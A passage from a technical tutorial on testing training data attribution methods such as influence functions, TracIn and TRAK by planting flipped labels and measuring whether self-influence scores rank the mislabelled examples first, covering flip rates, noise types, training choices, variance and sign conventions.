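# Testing training data attribution methods by flipping labels

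## Attribution scores and the idea of planting wrong labels

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example affects a trained model's behavior. An example is usually an input paired with a label, such as an email and the tag "spam". Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers it uses to compute predictions, until its predictions mostly agree with the labels. An attribution method takes the trained model and a chosen target output, such as the model's error on one email, and gives each training example an attribution score, a number that estimates its effect on that output. Researchers use these scores to explain predictions, put a value on data, and look for faulty or malicious examples.

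Attribution methods use different approximations and may rank the same examples quite differently, so anyone who relies on one needs a way to check it. A common check is to give a known fraction of the training examples wrong labels, train a model on the resulting data, and see whether the attribution scores rank the mislabeled examples at the top.

### From leave-one-out to the attribution formulas

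The formulas use four terms. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly a model with parameters θ predicts the label of example z. The gradient ∇L(z, θ) lists how fast that loss changes with each parameter. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, here averaged over the training set. It describes how the gradient changes as the parameters change. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved during training.

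Most methods start from a counterfactual: how would the model behave if one example had never been in the training set? Write S for a training set of n examples, θ(S) for the parameters that training on S produces, and S∖z for the same set without example z. The leave-one-out effect of z on a target example z′ is then

LOO(z, z′) = L(z′, θ(S∖z)) − L(z′, θ(S))

A positive value means that the model does worse on z′ without z, so z helped.

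Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted an old tool from robust statistics to estimate this difference without retraining. They start from parameters θ that minimise the average training loss, where the average gradient is zero. Giving z a little extra weight ε disturbs that balance, and the minimum moves by approximately −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ). Removing z amounts to setting ε = −1/n. Multiplying the resulting shift by the gradient at the target gives the influence function, with the sign that matches the leave-one-out effect:

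IF(z, z′) = (1/n) ∇L(z′, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The inverse Hessian accounts for how tightly the other examples constrain the parameters; the tighter the constraint, the less removing z changes them. The derivation needs a strictly convex loss (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum) and a model that has reached that minimum. Neural networks generally meet neither condition. Practical versions add a stabilising constant to the Hessian and, because it has p² entries for a network with p parameters, approximate the product with H⁻¹.

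Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, set the counterfactual aside and followed the training run itself. When the optimiser takes a step of size η on z, the loss on z′ falls by roughly η ∇L(z, θ) · ∇L(z′, θ). Adding up these falls over every step that used z gives z's share of the total improvement on z′. Replaying every step is impractical, so their method, TracIn, approximates the sum with a handful of saved checkpoints θᵢ and the step sizes ηᵢ in force at the time:

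TracIn(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(z, θᵢ) · ∇L(z′, θᵢ)

With only the final checkpoint and no step size, the sum shrinks to a single gradient dot product. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *dattri*, a software library and benchmark for attribution, list it under the name Grad-Dot:

Grad-Dot(z, z′) = ∇L(z, θ) · ∇L(z′, θ)

Apart from the constant 1/n, this is the influence function without its inverse Hessian. It takes much less compute, but it ignores how the other examples constrain the model.

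*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) replaces a neural network with a linear approximation around its trained parameters. This turns the problem into logistic regression, a simple linear classifier that statisticians already understood, with the network's gradients as inputs. A random projection compresses those gradients from millions of entries to thousands while roughly preserving their dot products. TRAK then applies a simplified version of a known formula for leave-one-out effects in logistic regression, averages over several models trained on random subsets of the data, and shrinks the scores so that the smallest become zero. Averaging reduces differences caused only by the random seed, but each extra model requires another training run.

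### Self-influence

When z and z′ are the same example, the score is the example's self-influence, its effect on its own loss. For the influence function, self-influence is (1/n) ∇L(z, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ). For TracIn, it is the squared length of the example's gradient, weighted by step size and summed over checkpoints.

A wrongly labelled example should have high self-influence because little else in the data supports its label. If an ordinary work email is tagged as spam, for example, hundreds of similar emails tagged "not spam" push the model towards the correct tag, and only training on the mislabelled email itself lowers the loss on its wrong tag. Its loss therefore rises sharply when it is removed from the training data. When a correctly tagged work email is removed, the similar emails keep its loss low. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023)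 describes mislabelled examples as typically one of a kind, provided that errors are few and unsystematic. If half the work emails were tagged as spam, the wrong labels would support one another.

For logistic regression the size of the effect follows from Koh and Liang's formula. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the recorded label, right or wrong, and let x be the input. Self-influence is then proportional to

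(1 − p)² · xᵀ H⁻¹ x

The quantity xᵀ H⁻¹ x measures how unusual the input is. Suppose two emails have the same value of this quantity, and the model gives the recorded label a probability p of 0.95 for the clean email and 0.05 for the flipped one. Then (1 − p)² is 0.0025 for the clean email and 0.9025 for the flipped one, a ratio of 361. Since p alone determines the training loss, ranking by loss is an obvious alternative to ranking by self-influence.

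An unusual input raises self-influence even when its label is correct, so a high score is only a reason to inspect the example. In *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) ranked the images in the unmodified MNIST dataset of handwritten digits by self-influence, inspected the top 20 by hand, and judged 16 of them wrongly labelled or ambiguous.

### Why attribution scores are hard to check

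The natural way to check an example's score is to retrain the model without that example and compare the predicted change in the model's output with the actual change. Leave-one-out correlation does this for many examples and reports the correlation between the two. It requires training a new model for every example removed. Deng and colleagues, for example, trained 5,000 models for each of two classifiers on a 5,000-image sample of MNIST. Every method did better than chance with logistic regression, but none did well with a small neural network.

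That failure may be due as much to the measure as to the methods. Two training runs on identical data usually produce somewhat different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random, and removing one example among thousands often has a smaller effect than this noise. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) shows this clearly with a small network trained on data about concrete. The outputs of the retrained models were noisy and nearly alike whichever example was missing, and their correlation with the predictions was close to zero. The correlation appeared when the researchers averaged over a very large number of random seeds, which indicates that noise had been hiding it.

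Averaging over seeds gives the expected leave-one-out effect, which *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) treats as principled but extremely demanding to estimate. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) says that estimating one example's effect to within a standard deviation of σ requires at least on the order of 1/σ² models. Halving the standard deviation therefore quadruples the number of models, and estimating the effects of all n training examples multiplies it by n. In *LoRIF* (2026), measuring the effects of removing just 50 text sequences, with 50 seeds, took 2,550 training runs.

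As a shortcut to full retraining, Koh and Liang removed each example from a convolutional network's training data and continued training from the existing parameters. The resulting changes had a correlation of 0.86 with the predicted ones. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) objects that such estimates may partly reflect the additional training, especially when the network has not converged, as Koh and Liang's had not. Pruthi and colleagues also object to measuring influence by removing examples, because if the data contain two copies of an influential example, deleting one may change nothing even though the two together matter a good deal.

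Park and colleagues proposed removing many examples at once, so that the effect is large enough to measure. Their linear datamodeling score (LDS) works as follows. For a target z′ and a random subset S′ of the training data, the attribution method's prediction is the sum of its scores over the examples in S′:

g(z′, S′) = Σ score(z, z′), over all z in S′

The tester trains models on many such subsets, records their outputs on z′, and computes the Spearman rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs. The LDS is this correlation averaged over many targets. In the original set-up, Park and colleagues drew 100 subsets, each half the size of the training set, and trained five models on each, for a total of 500.

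Even then, some noise remains. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) compared the variance from retraining with the variance from changing the subset. The median ratio of the first to the second was 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, against 0.19 and 0.39 for two language tasks. Retraining noise divides the measured (Pearson) correlation by √(1 + λ/R), where λ is this ratio and R is the number of models per subset. At a ratio of 3.43 and five models per subset, a method with perfect predictions would reach a correlation of only about 0.77. The paper's corrections reproduce the usual five-model score with two to five times fewer retrainings, but each is still a full retraining. *Bergson* (2026), which describes another attribution library, therefore pairs LDS with a retrieval test on synthetic facts, as a substitute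 for models too large to retrain hundreds of times.

Testing with planted label errors avoids most of this computation. The tester knows which labels are wrong because the tester changed them, and a single training run is enough for a first result. However, the known answer only identifies the bad labels, whereas LOO and LDS concern how much the model would change without given examples. Park and colleagues accept detecting mislabelled data as a useful proxy, but warn that the results may depend too heavily on the task to be compared across settings. Mucsányi and colleagues are more favourable. They think someone who wants to clean a dataset has no particular interest in how well a score imitates retraining, and should judge the method by how well it helps clean the data.

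### The spam experiment of 2017

The label-flipping test began as an application of influence functions. Koh and Liang checked influence functions against retraining in one part of their paper, and in another they presented finding wrong labels as one of the possible uses (section 5.4). They were concerned that labels from users or crowdworkers are often wrong, that attackers can corrupt them deliberately, and that nobody can review a large dataset in full. A good ranking would let a human expert look first at the examples that matter.

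They used the Enron1 spam dataset, with 4,147 training emails and 1,035 test emails, and represented each email by the words it contains, ignoring their order. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of the training emails, about 415 of them, and trained a logistic regression model on the result. They then computed a self-influence score for each training email, using the email itself as the target because they did not allow any method in the comparison to use the test data.

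Koh and Liang then simulated the expert by going down the ranking, checking a growing fraction of the training emails and correcting every flipped label they found. They compared three orders: by influence, by highest training loss, and at random. Random order is the baseline, since checking 20% of the emails this way finds about 20% of the flipped labels. For each order, they recorded the fraction of flipped labels found and the model's accuracy on the test emails. They repeated the experiment 40 times, each with a different random set of flips.

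Influence outperformed both alternatives. The fraction of flipped labels found varied too little across the 40 repeats to show on the plot, so the random choice of flips does not explain the result. Koh and Liang gave the results as curves without a table of values, so the ordering is clearer than the size of the margin. The conditions were also favourable, because logistic regression comes close to meeting the assumptions behind the influence function and random flips are about as unsystematic as errors can be.

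### How an application became a standard test

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, used the simulated inspection to compare their own method with influence functions. Their method writes a prediction as a weighted sum over training examples, and they inspected the examples with the largest weights first. The task was to tell automobiles from horses in CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped, which lowered test accuracy to 0.55. Averaged over five random splits, the two methods found the same number of flipped labels, and both beat random order. With the standard classification loss, each weight is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the example's label. Ranking by weight is therefore the same as ranking by training loss in the same model, so this was not strictly a test of self-influence.

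Two years later, Pruthi and colleagues cited both experiments as precedent and explicitly used the procedure as an evaluation technique. They changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST. On CIFAR-10, TracIn found more than 80% of the wrong labels in the first 20% of its ranking, while influence functions and representer points found less than 50%. The comparison covers only last-layer versions of the methods, because the full Hessian required too much computation.

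By 2024 Deng and colleagues had made the detection of flipped labels one of three measures in their benchmark, alongside leave-one-out correlation and LDS. The 10% rate of the spam experiment has lasted: Zhu and Cangelosi use it, and so does *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025), which sets out the test in its current form:

1. **Flip.** Choose a flip rate π, often 10%, and change the labels of that fraction of the training examples to wrong ones. Keep the record of which labels changed, the corruption mask, away from everything except the grading.
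2. **Train.** Train the model on the corrupted data as if all the labels were correct, saving checkpoints if the attribution method needs them.
3. **Score.** Compute the self-influence of every training example, using the label the model was trained on.
4. **Rank.** Sort the examples from the highest score to the lowest.
5. **Grade.** Compare the ranking with the corruption mask, usually by AUC-ROC, the probability that a random flipped example scores above a random clean one.

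## Flipping the labels and training the model

The difficulty of a label-flipping test depends largely on how the tester flips the labels and trains the model. Flipping a few labels at random and training briefly makes the test easy, while swapping labels between similar classes and training until the network has learned the wrong ones makes it hard. A method that passes the easy test may do poorly on the hard one.

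### How many labels to flip

Published tests use very different flip rates. Pruthi and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels, the same rate as in the spam experiment. In *quanda*, a toolkit for evaluating attribution methods, Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues (2024) flipped 30% of the labels in Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, tried rates from 5% to 40% on CIFAR-10, and Yeh and colleagues used 40% in their two-class test. Label errors in real datasets are often rarer than in these tests. In *AQuA*, a benchmark of label-error detectors, Goswami, Sanil and colleagues (2023) cite an estimate that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten widely used datasets. They call it unrealistic to corrupt more than half of the labels, as some studies do.

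Flipping only a small share of the labels keeps the errors isolated, which makes their self-influence high, but it leaves few errors to find. In a training set of 1,000 examples, a 2% rate gives 20 flipped labels. If one of those 20 examples moves from the top of the ranking to the bottom, the AUC-ROC drops by 0.05.

At a high flip rate π, the wrong labels begin to support one another, and this happens at lower rates when there are fewer classes. Suppose each flipped label goes to one of the other C − 1 classes with equal probability. Within each true class, a share 1 − π of the examples keeps the correct label, and each wrong label gets a share π/(C − 1). The correct label remains the most common as long as π is below (C − 1)/C. With ten classes and a 60% flip rate, 40% of the cats are still labelled "cat" and fewer than 7% carry any particular wrong label. With two classes and a 40% flip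 rate, the split is 60 to 40, which helps explain the low test accuracy in Yeh and colleagues' experiment.

Even with ten classes, though, a high flip rate makes the errors harder to find. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the image network ViT-S on CIFAR-10 with random flips. When they raised the rate from 20% to 60%, AUC-ROC fell from 0.912 to 0.734 for self-influence in the final model and from 0.985 to 0.842 for TracIn. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) explains that, in general, detectors of this kind need a model that behaves differently on clean and wrong labels, and a model stops doing so when it can no longer make out the regularities in the data.

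The flip rate also changes what some measures mean. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, inspect as many top-ranked examples as there are wrong labels and report the share of wrong labels missed. On CIFAR-10, ranking by training loss missed 9.0% at a flip rate of 20% and 8.5% at 50%. The lower figure does not mean that detection is easier at 50%, because a random ranking would miss 80% of wrong labels at the 20% rate but only 50% at the 50% rate. AUC-ROC is better for comparing results across flip rates, because a random ranking scores 0.5 at any rate.

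Flipping 10% of the labels is a reasonable default for most purposes. This rate is close to the error rates of some real datasets, allows comparison with earlier work, and gives 5,000 flipped labels on a dataset the size of CIFAR-10. Testing a second, higher rate shows how quickly the method's performance drops as more labels are flipped.

### Which wrong label to assign

Researchers usually describe label errors with a noise transition matrix, a table that gives the probability of each recorded label for each true class. George and colleagues distinguish uniform noise, where a single error rate describes the whole table, from class-dependent noise, where some confusions are more common than others. When the noise depends on the input, the table changes from example to example. For instance, a blurred photograph may be more likely to get a wrong label than a sharp one.

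Uniform noise is the simplest to produce. The tester replaces each selected label with a different one chosen at random. Some implementations instead draw the new label from all C classes, including the original. On average, one draw in C then leaves the label unchanged, so a nominal flip rate of π becomes an actual rate of π(1 − 1/C). With ten classes, a nominal 10% becomes 9%, and with two classes it becomes 5%. The corruption mask should mark only the labels that changed. If it marks every label the tester redrew, some examples marked as flipped are clean, and even a perfect method cannot reach an AUC-ROC of 1.

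To make the errors more realistic, Pruthi and colleagues trained a model on the correct labels and then changed each selected label to the wrong class that this model scored highest. An image of a cat is then more likely to be labeled "dog" than "truck". The procedure requires one extra training run, and the errors depend on the model used to choose them. If the tester uses the same architecture throughout, the test contains the wrong labels that this architecture scores highest. The procedure also doesn't determine which examples are mislabeled, so it doesn't reproduce people's tendency to mislabel ambiguous images more often than clear ones.

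An easier way to get plausible confusions is to give each class a fixed partner and flip labels only to that partner. Researchers call this asymmetric or pairflip noise. Since all the wrong labels in a class are the same, the correct label loses its majority at a flip rate of 50%, however many classes there are.

Some testers flip labels in only one class, to imitate annotators who systematically overlook something. In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) kept only the fours and nines in MNIST and relabelled 20% of the nines as fours. They scored each training image by its average influence on the test images the model got wrong, instead of by self-influence. With a threshold of 0.5, they flagged almost 90% of the flipped images and 0.40% of the others.

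They then changed 20% of the positive labels for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) to negative in CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. X-rays with flipped labels again tended to score higher, but the scores separated them from the other X-rays much less clearly. Of the ten training images most harmful to the model's prediction for one misclassified X-ray, three had flipped labels, compared with all ten in the corresponding MNIST example. The type of noise was the same in both tests, so it cannot explain the difference. The CheXpert images were harder to classify, the network was deeper, and the Hessian covered only its last layer, but the experiment does not show how much each of these contributed.

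With one-class flips, the recorded label alone partly reveals which examples were flipped. In the MNIST experiment, every flipped image is labelled "4", while about 45% of the clean images are labelled "9". Ranking every image labelled "4" above every image labelled "9", without looking at the images, would give an AUC-ROC of about 0.72. Computing the AUC-ROC only among the images labelled "4" removes this advantage.

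### Synthetic flips and real mistakes

Goswami and colleagues compared four detectors on uniform, asymmetric, class-dependent and input-dependent noise, at rates of up to 40%. They concluded that uniform and asymmetric noise were the easiest to detect. One of the detectors, CINCER, uses the difference between the model's score for the recorded label and its highest score for any other class. On a dataset of heartbeat recordings, CINCER's weighted F1 (a combination of precision and recall, on a scale to 100) was 88.4 for uniform noise, 83.0 for asymmetric noise, 78.4 for input-dependent noise and 75.7 for class-dependent noise. Its results for class-dependent noise varied widely between datasets, with a score of 100 on a dataset of mushrooms and 44.9 on one of handwritten digits.

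These scores should be interpreted carefully because weighted F1 gives most of its weight to the clean examples. A detector that flags nothing would average 75.8 over flip rates of 2%, 10% and 40%. Another of the four detectors, AUM, scored between 75.0 and 76.0 for uniform noise on 15 of the 16 datasets, so it may have detected few mislabeled examples. AQuA is better evidence that the type of noise matters than of how large the effect is.

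Pickler and colleagues compare synthetic and human errors more cleanly, using the same images and the same network for both. The human labels come from CIFAR-10N, for which three people labelled each CIFAR-10 training image. Its "worst" version uses a wrong label wherever at least one of the three made a mistake, which makes 40.2% of the labels wrong. Ranking by training loss missed 15.8% of these errors, compared with 9.0% of uniform flips at a 20% flip rate and 8.5% at a 50% rate. Because the human error rate lies between those two rates, the rate alone is unlikely to account for the difference. On CIFAR-100, at a 20% flip rate, the same ranking missed 12.6% of uniform flips and 49.3% of pairflips, which change a label to a fixed partner class.

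For attribution scores themselves, the clearest evidence comes from Li, Fan and colleagues. They trained ViT-S for 40 epochs, until it had learned nearly all the wrong labels, and measured the AUC-ROC of self-influence in the final model and of TracIn over five checkpoints:

| Labels | Wrong labels | Self-influence | TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform flips | 20% | 0.912 | 0.985 |
| CIFAR-10, one human annotator | 17.2% | 0.837 | 0.985 |
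| CIFAR-10, worst human label | 40.2% | 0.747 | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform flips | 60% | 0.734 | 0.842 |
| CIFAR-100, uniform flips | 20% | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| CIFAR-100, human labels | 40.2% | 0.797 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-100, uniform flips | 60% | 0.840 | 0.918 |

Self-influence does noticeably worse on human errors than on uniform flips at a similar rate. On CIFAR-100, it does worse with 40% human errors than with 60% uniform flips. TracIn, by contrast, scores the same on CIFAR-10 whether the errors come from one annotator or from random flips at about the same rate. A test with only uniform flips would understate the gap between the two methods.

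Human errors are not always harder to detect than synthetic ones. When Li, Fan and colleagues moved 40% of CIFAR-100 labels to a similar class, TracIn scored 0.709, against 0.920 for human labels with the same share of errors. Annotators had chosen a class from the same broad group as the true one in only 35% of the human errors on CIFAR-100, so most were less confusing than the synthetic swaps. The human errors that are hard to detect tend to be on ambiguous images. In CIFAR-10H, another set of human labels for CIFAR-10, the researchers' own gradient-based detector found 39% of the errors on images where at least 90% of annotators had chosen the true class, and 11–18% of those on the remaining images.

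With human labels, the tester cannot set the error rate, and the corruption mask is only as accurate as the reference labels. When a dataset has no reference labels, experts may check only the examples that a method flags. Goswami and colleagues point out that this measures the method's precision but not how many errors it missed. A sensible plan is to run uniform flips for comparison with other studies, then repeat the test at the same actual flip rate with swaps between similar classes, and add human labels where a verified set exists.

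### Training on the corrupted labels

The tester must train the model on the flipped labels. If the tester trained it on the original labels and flipped some only for scoring, the model would give most of the flipped labels a probability p close to zero, and the factor (1 − p)² in the self-influence formula would be close to 1. Almost any score that includes the loss gradient would then separate flipped from clean examples, even though the flipped labels had no effect on the model. Pruthi and colleagues allow TracIn scores for examples outside the training set, but remind readers that such examples had no part in producing the checkpoints. Starting from a checkpoint already trained on the same dataset with correct labels causes a milder form of this problem.

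A network trained on flipped labels may or may not learn them. If it doesn't, their loss stays high and ranking examples by loss finds them. If it does, their loss becomes small, and the attribution method has to detect that the network learned these examples differently from the rest. Both situations may occur in Pruthi and colleagues' paper. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 99.6% accuracy on training data with 10% of the labels flipped, so it must have learned at least 96% of the flipped labels. Their MNIST network reached only 89.94%, about what one would expect if it had learned the clean labels but not the flipped ones.

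A single training run can move from one situation to the other depending on when it is stopped. On the worst human labels of CIFAR-10, Li, Fan and colleagues measured an AUC-ROC of 0.980 for the loss of ViT-S after two epochs and 0.757 after 40. Regularisation, such as weight decay or random changes to the training images, has a similar effect to stopping early because it discourages a network from learning isolated labels. Using a network with too few parameters to fit the exceptions may also have this effect.

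Architecture therefore deserves as much attention as the flip rate. Jørgensen and colleagues tried several networks on MNIST and chose the one whose performance suffered most clearly from the flips. This ensures there is harm to trace, but their result then describes a network selected for its sensitivity to wrong labels. Someone who plans to use an attribution method on a particular model should test the method on that model, with its usual training settings, even if the flips do less damage there.

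To check that the flipped labels affected the model, the tester can train the same network on the original labels with the same settings and compare test accuracy. The accuracy of Pruthi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell from 93.4% to 87.0%. Bareeva and colleagues report 43% for their network with 30% flipped labels and 56% for a second network with the original labels, but they altered the second dataset in other ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of the flipped labels alone.

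A network can learn wrong labels and still classify new examples well, so test accuracy alone doesn't show whether it learned the flipped ones. Goswami and colleagues found that most classifiers were fairly robust to label noise and occasionally did better with it. On the heartbeat data, the classifiers' weighted F1 was 72.7 without added noise and 73.2 with uniform noise. A more direct check is to measure the share of flipped examples for which the network predicts the flipped label, and the share for which it predicts the original one. Any report of an AUC-ROC should include both shares, because they show whether the network mostly learned the flipped labels or still predicts the original ones.

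### Hiding the mask and repeating the test

The check just described uses the corruption mask, which is harmless if the tester only reports the result. If the tester uses the result to decide when to stop training, the method then depends on the mask, which nobody has in real use. The same is true if the tester chooses checkpoints, layers, the Hessian's stabilising constant or the behaviour function by their AUC-ROC on the flipped labels.

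Pickler and colleagues' experiments suggest how much known label errors can help in choosing when to stop training. They trained networks for twice the usual time, saved the outputs of every epoch, and chose the best epoch for ranking by loss using a small part of the training data whose label errors were known. They then graded the ranking on other examples. On a dataset of human movements with 20% of the labels flipped, ranking at the usual stopping time missed 32.7% of the flipped labels. Choosing the epoch using known errors in 1% of the training data reduced this to 9.7%, and using 10% reduced it to 3.9%. On CIFAR-10 with uniform flips at the same rate, the gain was negligible, and a tester cannot know in advance which case applies.

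It is safest to choose every setting without using the mask. Pickler and colleagues selected the training settings for their main benchmark by accuracy on held-out data with the same kind of label noise, and Li, Fan and colleagues chose the learning rate in a similar way. The order of the data can also leak information. In the CheXpert experiment, the positive cases were grouped together in the dataset, so the flipped ones were too. Shuffling kept this from affecting training, but such clusters can distort the ranking if a method gives many examples the same score and the software breaks ties by position in the file.

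A single run is not enough to support a small difference between methods, because the result depends on both which labels the tester flipped and the randomness of training. Li, Zhao and colleagues averaged over three training seeds but used the same corruption mask each time, so their error bars show how much results vary between training runs but not between different sets of flipped labels. If the mask contains unusually many ambiguous images, all three runs have the same disadvantage.

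A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Let σ_m² be the variance of the AUC-ROC between masks, and σ_s² its variance between training runs on the same mask. With M masks and S training runs for each, the variance of the average is

σ_m²/M + σ_s²/(M·S)

With only one mask, the first term stays at σ_m² however many seeds the tester adds. Suppose both standard deviations are 0.01 and the tester can do only nine runs. Nine seeds on one mask give an average with a standard error of about 0.0105, although calculating it from the spread between the runs would give 0.0033. Three masks with three seeds each reduce the standard error to 0.0067, and nine masks, each with a new seed, reduce it to 0.0047. Drawing a new mask and a new seed for every run therefore gives the most precise average. Running several seeds per mask is useful when the tester also wants to know which source of variation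 is larger.

If the tester varies only the mask, every run shares the same starting parameters and the same random choices in training, so a result that depends on them will look stable. Koh and Liang could safely vary only the mask because training a logistic regression model leads to the same solution from any starting point, but training a neural network may not. With human labels, the annotators' mistakes form one fixed mask, so the tester can vary only the seeds and the subset of the data.

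Whatever the design, all the methods should score the same trained models with the same masks. The tester can then compute the difference in AUC-ROC between methods within each run, so that an unusually easy mask or a lucky seed does not favour one method.

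## Turning attribution into one score per training example

An attribution method estimates how much each training example affects the model's output on each target example. With n training examples and m targets, this gives an n × m matrix of scores. The label-flipping test requires one score per training example, so the tester has to reduce each row to a single number.

Self-influence uses the training examples as the targets and keeps only the diagonal of the matrix, which measures how much each example supports its own label. To measure how much a training example helps or harms the model on other examples, trusted-set scoring uses held-out examples with verified labels as the targets and averages each row.

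Self-influence and trusted-set scores can disagree. An oddly worded work email tagged as spam may have high self-influence but hardly affect the trusted emails, because none of them resembles it. If half the work emails are wrongly tagged as spam, their self-influence is low, but each still pushes the model towards the wrong answer on trusted work emails. Trusted-set scoring can find these repeated errors, but someone has to verify the trusted labels first.

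Scoring against trusted examples and self-influence also require different amounts of computation. For gradient methods, the tester can average the gradients of all the trusted examples and compare each training gradient with the average, so the influence function needs only one product with the inverse Hessian. Self-influence needs a separate product for every training example, unless the method stores an approximation of the Hessian that is easy to invert. Neither approach requires scores for every pair of training examples, a matrix that would have about two billion entries for a training set of 45,000.

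### Which end of the ranking is suspicious

With the leave-one-out sign used so far, a positive score means that the training example helps on the target. A flipped example helps the model fit its own wrong label, so its self-influence should be large and positive. It should harm the model on trusted examples, so its average score there should be negative. To put the suspicious examples at the top in both cases, the tester ranks by

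D(z) = score(z, z) for self-influence

D(z) = −(1/m) Σ score(z, z′), over all z′ in the trusted set

Papers differ on whether harmful examples get positive or negative scores. *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines influence as the change in validation loss after removing an example, so harmful examples have negative scores. Jørgensen and colleagues give them positive scores. *Integrated Influence* (Yang, Gu and Sun, 2025) measures how much an example's presence changes the loss, so an example that lowers its own loss has negative self-influence. Yang, Gu and Sun reverse this sign before ranking.

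Attributing a different model output can also reverse the sign, because a good model has a low loss but a high logit for the correct class. A logit is the score that a classifier gives a class before converting the scores to probabilities. Deng and colleagues' library lets the user attribute a logit instead of the loss. If the tester uses Grad-Dot on the last layer and attributes the logit of each example's recorded label, the self-influence is −(1 − p)‖f‖², where p is the probability of the recorded label and f is the vector of features entering the last layer. Flipped examples have a low p, so they now tend to get the most negative scores and rank at the bottom.

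A sign error in the scores turns an AUC-ROC of A into 1 − A. With two flipped and five clean examples, there are ten pairs of one flipped and one clean example. If the flipped example has the higher score in nine pairs, the AUC-ROC is 0.9. Multiplying every score by −1 reverses every comparison, so the flipped example has the higher score in only one pair and the AUC-ROC is 0.1.

An AUC-ROC far below 0.5 is a reason to check the code, but the scores shouldn't be reversed automatically, because even a correctly implemented method can rank flipped examples below clean ones. It is better to check the sign of the scores before looking at which labels were flipped. Self-influence cannot be negative when the measured output is the loss and the Hessian is positive definite, so a negative value suggests a sign error. For trusted-set scoring, the tester can check the scores for pairs of correctly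 labelled examples from the same class, which should mostly help each other.

Taking the absolute value is a related mistake. It doesn't change self-influence scores that are already positive, but when influence is measured on a trusted set, it ranks the most harmful examples alongside the most helpful ones.

### What self-influence computes

Linear regression shows most clearly what goes into the score. Let x be an example's input and r its residual, the recorded value minus the model's prediction. Let X be the matrix whose rows are all the training inputs. For the squared loss:

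- The loss is r²/2.
- The gradient is −r x, so its squared length is r²‖x‖².
- The influence-function self-influence is r²h, where h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x.

The last line follows from the formula (1/n) ∇Lᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L, since the average Hessian is XᵀX/n and the two factors of n cancel. The quantity h is the example's leverage, which is how much the model's prediction for the example moves when the example's recorded value moves by one unit. Leverage lies between 0 and 1 and averages the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. *Influence Sketching* (2016) describes it as a measure of how extreme an input is, and illustrates how closely a regression line follows points with extreme inputs.

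All three quantities contain r² and differ only in what multiplies it. For the loss, the multiplier doesn't depend on the input. For the gradient length, it depends on the size of the input, and for the influence function, it depends on how unusual the input is compared with the rest of the data (its leverage). The gradient length is therefore, like the loss, a natural baseline for any attribution method in this test. *TICDA* (2026), which scores the rows of a table that a model receives as worked examples, uses the same product of leverage and squared residual as the influence function.

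Suppose a model has 10 parameters and 1,000 training examples, so the average leverage is 0.01. A flipped example with average leverage and a residual of 1 has a self-influence of 0.01. A clean example with average leverage and a residual of 0.2 has a self-influence of 0.0004. But a clean example with the same residual and a leverage of 0.25 also scores 0.01, so its score doesn't distinguish it from the flipped example.

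Residuals also appear in scores between different examples. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (Geertsema and Geertsema, 2026) proves that for squared and logistic loss, a training example's influence on any prediction is its residual multiplied by the sensitivity of that prediction to the example's label. To a first approximation, deleting an example is the same as changing its label to the model's prediction for it. If the model fits the label exactly, the label doesn't change and the influence is zero. Yang and colleagues reach the same conclusion and call it counterintuitive, because an example that the model fits perfectly may still have shaped the model together with its neighbours.

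This matters for flipped labels because a model that bends strongly towards a wrong label also shrinks its residual. In linear regression, let e be the error on the example when the model trains without it. The ordinary residual is then r = (1 − h)e, and the self-influence becomes

r²h = h(1 − h)²e²

For a fixed e, the influence function's score rises until the leverage h is 1/3 and then falls back to zero. The score is 0.081e² at a leverage of 0.1 but only 0.009e² at 0.9. Between the same two leverages, the true increase in the example's loss after removal rises from 0.095e² to 0.495e². The influence function therefore gives a low score to the example whose removal would change its own loss most.

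*Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) reports a similar underestimate, by a factor of 1/(1 − h), for predictions on test examples. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) derives a partial correction for self-influence by also removing the example from the Hessian, which again divides the score by 1 − h. At the average leverage of 0.01 in the example above, this division changes the score by only about 1%, but it matters much more for a model flexible enough to fit individual labels.

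### The same calculation for a classifier

In a neural network classifier, the last layer multiplies the features f by a weight matrix, and the softmax function turns the resulting logits into probabilities p. Let y be the recorded label, written as a vector with a 1 for the recorded class and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weight matrix is (p − y)fᵀ, and its squared length is

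‖p − y‖² ‖f‖²

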